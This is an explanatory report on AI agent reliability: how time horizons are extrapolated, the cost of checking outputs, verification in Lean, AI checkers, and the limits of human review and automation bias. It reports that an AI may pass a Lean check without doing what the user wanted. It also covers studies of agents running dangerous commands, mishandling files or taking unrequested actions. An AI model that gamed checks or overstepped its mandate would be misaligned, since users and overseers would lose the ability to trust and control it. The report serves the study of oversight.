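Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well, so people estimate it by extending a curve fitted to lower success rates. The estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

The simplest comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied it to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent's chance of failing, called the *hazard rate*, is the same in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then declines with task length the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The arithmetic is the same as for the chains of steps discussed earlier, with minutes in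 place of steps.

The horizon T_p at any success rate p then follows from the 50% horizon T_50:

T_p = T_50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is again about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. So a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could reliably measure, has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard rate by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the rate change over the course of a task. If the curve's extra parameter, k, is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for most of the recent ones. For people, k was about 0.37. Bigger models had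 lower hazard rates throughout, but k was not clearly linked to model size.

Ord then withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that a more flexible curve will always fit better, but that finding k significantly below 1 for every single model was convincing. The change makes agents look better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks that matter to someone who needs high reliability. The formula becomes

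T_p = T_50 × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents. For the model with a 16-hour horizon, the two curves give:

| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

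A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes on the constant-hazard curve and about two minutes on the Weibull curve.

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. By the same formula, a person with a 16-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of less than a second. That seems absurd and suggests that the curve fails for very short tasks, although people do slip more often than one might think. In a post on how its modelling choices affect time horizons, METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

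A k below 1 also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR's data record whether a model completed each task, not when it went wrong. In the 2025 paper, Ord pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard rate fall even if the rate within each task is constant, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. So Hamilton's result is compatible with the evidence that an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes.

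METR's S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, with METR's slightly better overall. The two curves are almost the same at middling success rates but differ at very high and very low ones. Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on easy tasks, where failures might occur once in 10,000 attempts, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR has about 230.

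Even a single type of curve can give very different answers. METR's can be extended to any success rate with the formula

T_p = T_50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. But models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The implied 99% horizon is then about four minutes, around twelve times as long, although nothing about the model has changed.

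Task length may also be a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. If so, a firm that splits half-hour jobs into two-minute pieces may find that each piece fails nearly as often as the whole job did. The firm would expect far fewer failures if it assumed that difficulty rises smoothly with task length.

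### Whether high reliability follows the same trend

The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to do so as well. That expectation is about the rate of growth, so it could be right even if today's 99% horizon is under a minute. Even a horizon that short would become long fairly quickly if it doubled every few months.

If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the constant-hazard curve is right, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. With the Weibull curve, the lag is about three years. When Ord first made this calculation, with horizons doubling every seven months, the lag was about four years even with constant hazard.

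The same trend implies that failures on a task of fixed length fall tenfold about every 12 months with constant hazard, or every 20 months with the Weibull. At those rates, an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% in two years or a little over three. A constant time per tenfold cut matches the Princeton researchers' expectation that each cut is about as hard as the last, though they and METR can still disagree about how long each one takes.

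Their measurements are also less contradictory than they look. Suppose an agent always succeeds on four of ten tasks, always fails on four, and succeeds half the time on two. A better agent always succeeds on seven, always fails on one, and succeeds half the time on two. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but outcome consistency hasn't changed, because the better agent is still erratic on two tasks, though harder ones. A firm whose task stayed the same would eventually find the agent dependable, while a firm that always gave the agent the hardest work it could manage would find it as erratic as ever.

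This explanation is only partial. GAIA's questions don't change, so consistency on them should have risen once the erratic zone had passed most of them, but by mid-2026 it had barely risen. METR also gives each model a fixed, clearly specified task and tries to find a setup that brings out its best performance, whereas Rabanser and colleagues reworded requests and broke tools, which is closer to what a customer-service agent meets in practice. A 99% horizon of any length would also not show which one attempt in a hundred had failed.

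METR's evidence for a shared trend covers only the 50% and 80% horizons, and newer results make even that less certain. The 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 (59 minutes against 15), and about ten times for Opus 4.6. If the gap is widening, reliability is improving more slowly than the headline 50% horizon. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and failures on easy tasks and errors in estimated task lengths both tend to lower the 80% figure. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves to the data raises that figure by up to 100%, which would remove most of the apparent widening.

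The speed of METR's headline trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's expectation is therefore reasonable, though unproven, for self-contained tasks that a program can mark, and 99% reliability on tasks of useful length may be only a few years behind 50%. There is much less reason to expect the same pace on everyday work. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, but those figures come from the kind of work firms would delegate.

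## What it costs to check an answer

If an AI system is too unreliable to work alone, a firm can still use it by having someone check the output. The verification cost has to stay below what the AI saves. The check also has to be good at catching errors, and its *detection rate* is the share it catches.

### Adding a check to the calculation

In the earlier example, a person does a task for $50 and gets it wrong 1% of the time, while an AI does it for $1. Suppose an error costs $10,000 and the AI makes one 5% of the time. Including errors, the person costs $150 per task on average and the AI costs $501, so the firm can't give the AI the task unless someone checks its work.

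Let the check cost v and catch a share D of the errors. When it catches an error, the person redoes the task at the usual average cost of $150. When it misses one, the firm loses $10,000. With c_a for the AI's price and e_a for its error rate, the average cost per task is

c_a + v + e_a × [150 × D + 10,000 × (1 − D)]

| Who does the task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Person | $150 |
| AI, no check | $501 |
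| AI, $20 check that catches 90% of errors | $78 |
| AI, $20 check that catches 14% of errors | $452 |
| AI, $100 check that catches 90% of errors | $158 |

With a good $20 check, the firm can use an AI it otherwise couldn't, at about half the cost of the person. With a $20 check that catches only 14% of errors, the firm pays three times what the person would cost. At $100, even the good check is too expensive, and the person keeps the task. To be worth buying, a check that catches 90% of errors has to cost less than about $92, and a $20 check has to catch at least 75%.

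Checking also changes the error rate that the task can tolerate. The good $20 check raises the limit from the earlier 1.49% to 11.4%, while the bad one raises it only to 1.50%.

If the AI improves until it errs less than about 0.23% of the time, even the good $20 check costs more than the errors it would catch. But the firm can only drop the check if it knows that the error rate is that low, and it has to check a lot of work to find out.

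The formula leaves out false alarms. If the checker also rejects one in ten correct outputs and the person redoes those, the $78 rises to about $92.

### Why a worker may not check

It is often the worker, rather than the firm, who decides how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort to spend on checking. The task then succeeds with probability

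p(d, s) = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s. The three terms cover the ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI fails and the worker notices and redoes the task correctly. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

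The worker weighs success against effort. For a given amount of checking per task, delegating twice as many tasks doubles both the gains and the losses, so a worker who benefits from delegating one task benefits from delegating them all. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking. When two of these options are almost equally good, a tiny difference in skill can change which is best.

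In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. The worker catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where s is the effort put into checking and α is the worker's skill at it. For a fairly fast worker, doing the task takes 1.1 units of effort. This worker does every task by hand if α is just below 0.31, but if α is just above 0.31, the worker delegates every task, puts about 0.7 units of effort into checking each one, and catches 30% of the AI's errors.

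The success rate then drops from 75% to 73%. The slightly better checker rationally accepts this drop because the saved effort makes up for the extra failures. The switch leaves the employer worse off, because success is worth almost twice as much to the employer as to the worker, and the employer bears less than a third of the burden of the worker's effort.

A better AI can also make results worse. Suppose the same worker is so bad at checking (α = 0.1) that checking is never worth the effort. When the AI's success rate passes about 67%, the worker switches from doing the task by hand to delegating it without checking. The worker's success rate then falls from 75% to 67%, and it doesn't recover until the AI's reaches 75%.

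Some changes are gradual. A slower worker, for whom the task costs 1.5 units, delegates whether or not checking is worthwhile. This worker doesn't check if α is below about 0.16, and checks a little more as α rises above that. The jumps also become gradual in a version of the model where delegating a larger share of tasks gets steadily more costly. Employers can encourage checking by paying for it, if they can see it happening.

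The paper also fits the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI's help, but took a third less time with the help. The AI alone got 14. If the clinician always started from the AI's answer, as the model assumes, these figures imply a detection rate of only 9%. But a difference of two cases could easily be chance, so this example illustrates the model rather than providing evidence for it.

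### One check for several steps

A firm can cut the cost of checking by checking less often. Demirer and colleagues describe chains of AI steps with a single check at the end, so a longer chain needs no more checking than a short one. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. If the AI does the three middle steps, the data scientist has to check only the report.

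The researchers tested three predictions of this model on about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do.

- **AI tasks should come in runs.** The average run was 1.45 tasks long, noticeably longer than when the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks at random.
- **People should use AI less in jobs where the suitable tasks are scattered.** Firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32% of them suited to AI, but people used AI for more of the job where those tasks were closer together. The pattern held across all occupations on a broad definition of "suited to AI". On a strict definition, there was no clear effect.
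- **A task should be likelier to go to AI if its neighbours do.** Having AI do the task immediately before or after raised the probability by 12 percentage points. The effect fell to 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared similar activities in different occupations, and tasks two places away then made no difference.

These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence about checking. The data record which tasks people gave to Claude, not how often they checked the results, and someone who has just used AI for one task may use it for the next out of habit. An average run of 1.45 tasks also means that more than half the runs were a single task, which saved no checks. Runs are probably longer now that agents can complete much longer tasks.

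The model also assumes that the final output is equally easy to check whichever earlier steps the AI did, which seems doubtful. A data scientist who found the data would know if half of it was missing, but one who only read a well-written report might not.

A small drop in the share of errors caught can cancel the saving from checking only at the end. Suppose a chain has three steps, the AI gets each wrong 5% of the time, and any error that reaches the end undetected costs $10,000. Checking every step costs $60 in total, while one check at the end costs $20. If both methods catch 90% of errors, they miss about the same number, and the firm saves $40 by checking only at the end. But if the final check catches less than about 87%, the extra errors cost more than the firm saves, even ignoring the cost of redoing failed work.

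### Why checking may not keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same comparison to a whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile. An investor in new companies may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experience helps because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them, but experienced people also cost more. If their wages rise faster than their skill, employing better experts makes checking dearer.

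A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a person, and checks the output when that costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first uses of AI to spread because people can judge them in seconds.

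Automation may also reduce the supply of people who can check answers. Lawyers learn to spot bad contracts partly by drafting contracts as juniors, and firms often automate junior work first. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on hands-on work and simulated practice. If hands-on work halves and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and every check costs twice as much. The checkers' corrections are also useful training data, which helps automate more of their work.

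The firm in the running example pays for every error, so it would want to buy the good $20 check. If it bore only $300 of each $10,000 loss, and customers or strangers bore the rest, an unchecked AI would cost the firm $16 per task, a checked one $25 and a person $53. Skipping the check would then be cheapest for the firm, but it would raise the total cost to everyone from $78 to $501 per task. Skipping is cheaper for the firm than checking whenever it bears less than about $500 of each loss. Catalini and colleagues conclude that unverified deployment can be "privately rational" even when it does more harm than good. A firm that checks anyway may lose business to competitors that skip the check.

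This account of why firms may check too little is convincing, but the model overstates how much work needs checking. In the model, AI work counts as productive only if people can afford to verify it, yet the break-even calculation shows that an unchecked AI can beat a person if its error rate is low enough. Better reliability can therefore replace some verification.

It is also unclear how quickly the cost of checking will fall. MIT Sloan's press summary, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. But in Catalini and colleagues' model, better records of what an AI did can shorten the wait to learn whether its work was right, and simulated practice can train new checkers. They don't measure how fast either is happening, so their prediction of a widening gap depends on assumptions about both rates.

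### Proofs that a computer can check

Difficult work isn't always expensive to check. Some of the most difficult work that AI has done, in mathematics, is among the cheapest.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point at which smooth motion breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI published a written proof together with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results according to fixed rules. A mathematician therefore doesn't have to follow the argument, or trust the AI that wrote it, to know that the formal theorem is true.

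People still have some checking to do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about what such a check is worth, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code. A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would catch, has since led OpenAI to retract three papers that had no Lean code.

But the post recommends running some tests on Lean code written by an AI before relying on it. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI may find a way to pass a check without doing what the user wanted. When the post appeared in November, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's papers.

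The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that a Lean check may give no confidence in the written argument, because an AI has to resolve ambiguities in the prose when translating it. Hansen proves that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve for every program. Hansen also finds that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written proof.

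The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written version, but the formal proof is still valid. The impossibility result also concerns mathematical text in general, so people can still translate particular proofs faithfully. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. With Lean, people still have to do some checking, but they may have to read only a few pages instead of hundreds.

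Understanding the proof takes much longer. In September, the mathematician Tao (2026) praised related results by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which had already been checked in Lean. The two had spent weeks reworking the arguments, which had significant AI input, into an acceptable form. By November there were so many new results that Tao listed three in order of how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The most digested had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean one.

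### Papers that a person has to understand

An academic conference needs to know more than whether a proof is correct. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has to choose the best papers and give researchers a useful place to meet. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Someone who writes a paper this way may be unable to answer basic questions about it.

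STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027 and limited each author to five submissions, but the public list shows 1,665, about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members. Other conferences have similar problems. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

The committee responded by making authors do some of the checking. Papers appear publicly online under their authors' names, so people have a reason not to submit something they can't defend. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission.

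Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video is a clever check because people struggle to explain a proof they don't understand, and a viewer can fairly easily notice when they are struggling. Watching all 1,665 videos at 25 minutes each would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member, much less than reading the papers carefully. But the video tests the author's understanding rather than the proof. A good researcher can give a clear talk about a flawed proof, and someone with a little knowledge might rehearse well enough to pass.

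Lean and the video therefore don't replace each other. A paper can pass Lean and still be dull, or unreadable to the people who might build on it. Checking many other kinds of work is more like the conference's problem than the mathematician's. A hospital's plan for reorganising its wards has no formal statement for a computer to test, so the only way to find out whether it is good may be to have an experienced person think about it, or to try it.

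### AI systems as checkers

AI could do some of that thinking too. STOC lets reviewers use language models to support their judgement but not replace it, and made submissions public partly so that reviewers could do this without breaching confidentiality. The year before, STOC had offered authors an optional AI check of their papers' mathematical rigour, but didn't pass the results to the committee.

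A good AI checker can save a lot of money. In the running example, replacing the $20 human check with an AI check that costs $1 and catches 90% of errors would cut the average cost per task from $78 to $59. Using both checks would cut it to about $34 if the person and the AI miss errors independently, because only 1% of errors would get past both.

An AI checker is less useful for deciding which outputs a person should check. Suppose it flags the most suspicious fifth of the outputs, which contain 90% of the errors, and the person checks only those. The firm saves $16 a task on human checking but lets more errors through, and the total cost rises from $78 to $107. This sorting makes more sense where errors cost less or human time costs more.

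There is some evidence that AI checkers can help, such as the earlier experiment in which a verifier screened an AI's answers to difficult questions. But a checker built from the same model as the worker, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes. For example, if a model generates a plausible but nonexistent legal precedent, another copy of the model may not flag it.

Extra copies of the checker can't fix this. Suppose the checker is blind to 40% of the worker's errors and catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 54% of all errors, and the average cost per task is $236. A second copy lowers the cost to about $210, but the shared errors alone cost the firm $200 a task, however many copies it adds. The person would be cheaper, at $150. With two checkers, the AI is cheaper than the person only if the checkers are blind to less than about 28% of its errors.

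Catalini and colleagues expect errors shared by AI systems and their AI checkers to do great damage. In their model, firms switch to AI checkers because they are cheap. More work then appears to be verified, while the AI drifts further from what people want. The size of this effect depends on a "correlation penalty", which they assume, without measuring it, to be much greater than one when AI checks AI. The model therefore explains how AI checking could create false confidence, but not how often it does.

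A firm could easily miss the problem if it judged the checker by how often it agreed with the worker, because shared errors would count as successes. Planting deliberate errors is a better test, but the checker may be good at finding those and still miss the errors that a similar model makes naturally.

The best protection is to give the checker something to rely on other than its own judgement. It can run the code, look up the booking in the airline's system, or open the case that a legal brief cites. Lean is an extreme example because its result doesn't depend on any AI's judgement. These checks can still miss errors they don't test for. Code can pass every test and still have a security hole, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the AI misunderstood the question when it wrote the formal statement.

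When there is no external source to check an answer against, people have to measure how often the AI checker catches the worker's real errors, so they need to be able to find those errors themselves. A sample of the work is enough to estimate the rate. The checker could then extend a few experts' judgement to far more work than they could read, as long as new errors resemble those in the sample.

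## What human reviewers catch and how much they can review

A few experts can vouch for an AI checker only if they find the errors in the work they sample. *Human review* is a person's inspection of an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. It can fail because there is more work than people can read, or because they miss errors in what they read. How much people review and how many errors they catch need to be measured separately, because a reviewer who spends half as long on each item can approve twice as many but may catch fewer errors.

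### How much people can review

Software firms keep good records of review, because programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total volume tripled while the number of people reviewing rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

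| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

If the 89% still held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

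The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy, so this measure leaves out undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

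Output at this company doubled even though human review became scarce. Human review limits output only while a firm requires it, and this firm let AI review, and eventually approve, many of the changes. The reviews that people still did showed signs of a bottleneck, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from a first human review to acceptance. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no cap on AI spending and many new projects.

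Public code shows a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers about 2,100 AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that had no trace of AI. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, though this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the share fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% for the same people before such agents existed.

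*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. It compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (small saved changes to a project), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

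The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They infer this from a model and did not time any reviewers. In the model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra AI output is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. With an elasticity that low, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only a limited amount.

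Review is a plausible cause of the loss. Pull requests rose by 150%, so much of the loss comes after programmers submit their code. But people also have to test software and decide what is worth releasing, and they may simply put more changes into each release. Demand may be a limit too. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. More reviewers might therefore have produced few extra releases that anyone wanted. The data leave out most software that firms write for internal use and contain little direct evidence about quality.

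### What people catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people answer these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of them.

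The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stayed equally good throughout. Fatigue or habit can explain the testers' decline, but not why they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

The testers also added very little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

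Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, which they might guard more carefully. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. The test used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the automated check blocks harmless ones.

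Figures from ordinary use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task. Some probably just prefer another approach, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

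Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People may also approve dangerous commands because they can't tell what the commands do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show the text of a command rather than its effect on the user's files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

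People did much better with clear descriptions in a smaller, independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions were unrequested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants whose approval was needed for every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of those the task required.

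The 60% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Unrequested actions made up more than a third of what Yan's participants saw, and some were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the design of a review affects how well people perform it.

### Rare errors and confident advice

People watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they watch. Psychologists call the decline over time the *vigilance decrement*, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes both effects as well documented. Anthropic's testers faced both problems, since a single dangerous command appeared in a long run of harmless ones.

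People can miss many of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those cells, even though they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

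Adding reviewers didn't help, because they shared the bias. A majority vote of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a single student did. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it makes results worse when most people are wrong.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a more accurate system makes fewer errors, but people miss a larger share of those that remain. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 15%, the errors that get through fall from 4% of outputs to 0.85%. The work is much safer, but the reviewer catches only one error in about 670 outputs, compared with one in 17 before. The case for paying the reviewer therefore weakens much more than the fall in the AI's error rate alone would suggest.

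Reviewers may also see an error and accept it because a machine produced it. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

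Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

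Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, asked 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI to diagnose six written cases. Half were offered error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the others were offered suggestions with deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. The second group's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

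Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how much worse the group with flawed advice did than doctors working alone. It combines the harm from wrong answers with the lost benefit of correct ones in half the group's cases.

A more recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), did include unaided doctors. In it, 13 family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. With AI help, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, up from 62% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it agreed with it 56% of the time, but unaided doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time. The 17-point gap suggests over-reliance but could be due to chance, and most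 of the agreement seems to occur because the same cases mislead both doctors and the AI. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Automation bias also varies with the kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to revise deliberately wrong marks on student work. Experts left overly harsh marks further from the correct ones when they believed an AI had given them, but this belief made no detectable difference when the marks were too lenient.

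Some research in real workplaces finds no over-reliance. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who receive computer-generated risk scores and finds no evidence that they use the scores as a shortcut. The scores seem to have little effect of any kind, so judges may be ignoring them rather than reviewing them well. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes contained no detectable sign that the doctors had copied the AI's assessments.

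What reviewers catch may depend more on their time and evidence than on whether an AI is involved. Courts in Los Angeles can rule against people who don't respond to a debt-collection lawsuit, after checking that the claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court staff have about four minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects that should have ruled one out, and the court granted all six.

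The researchers then gave law students training, a checklist and up to ten minutes a case. Students without AI rejected eight of the eleven cases with such serious defects. Other students had an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to the relevant passage in the court papers. They rejected nine, worked 26% faster and were about five percentage points more accurate on the average requirement. They followed some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, probably because the linked passages made the recommendations easy to check.

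### Review that slows work without making it safer

A reviewer who answers 100 prompts in a session at ten seconds each spends 17 minutes doing so. If that reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers, nearly all the dangerous commands still get through. In the earlier example, where an error costs $10,000, a check that catches 14% of errors leaves the AI three times as expensive as the person it replaces. Such a review slows use and adds little safety. It may even do harm if the firm relies on it and takes fewer precautions elsewhere.

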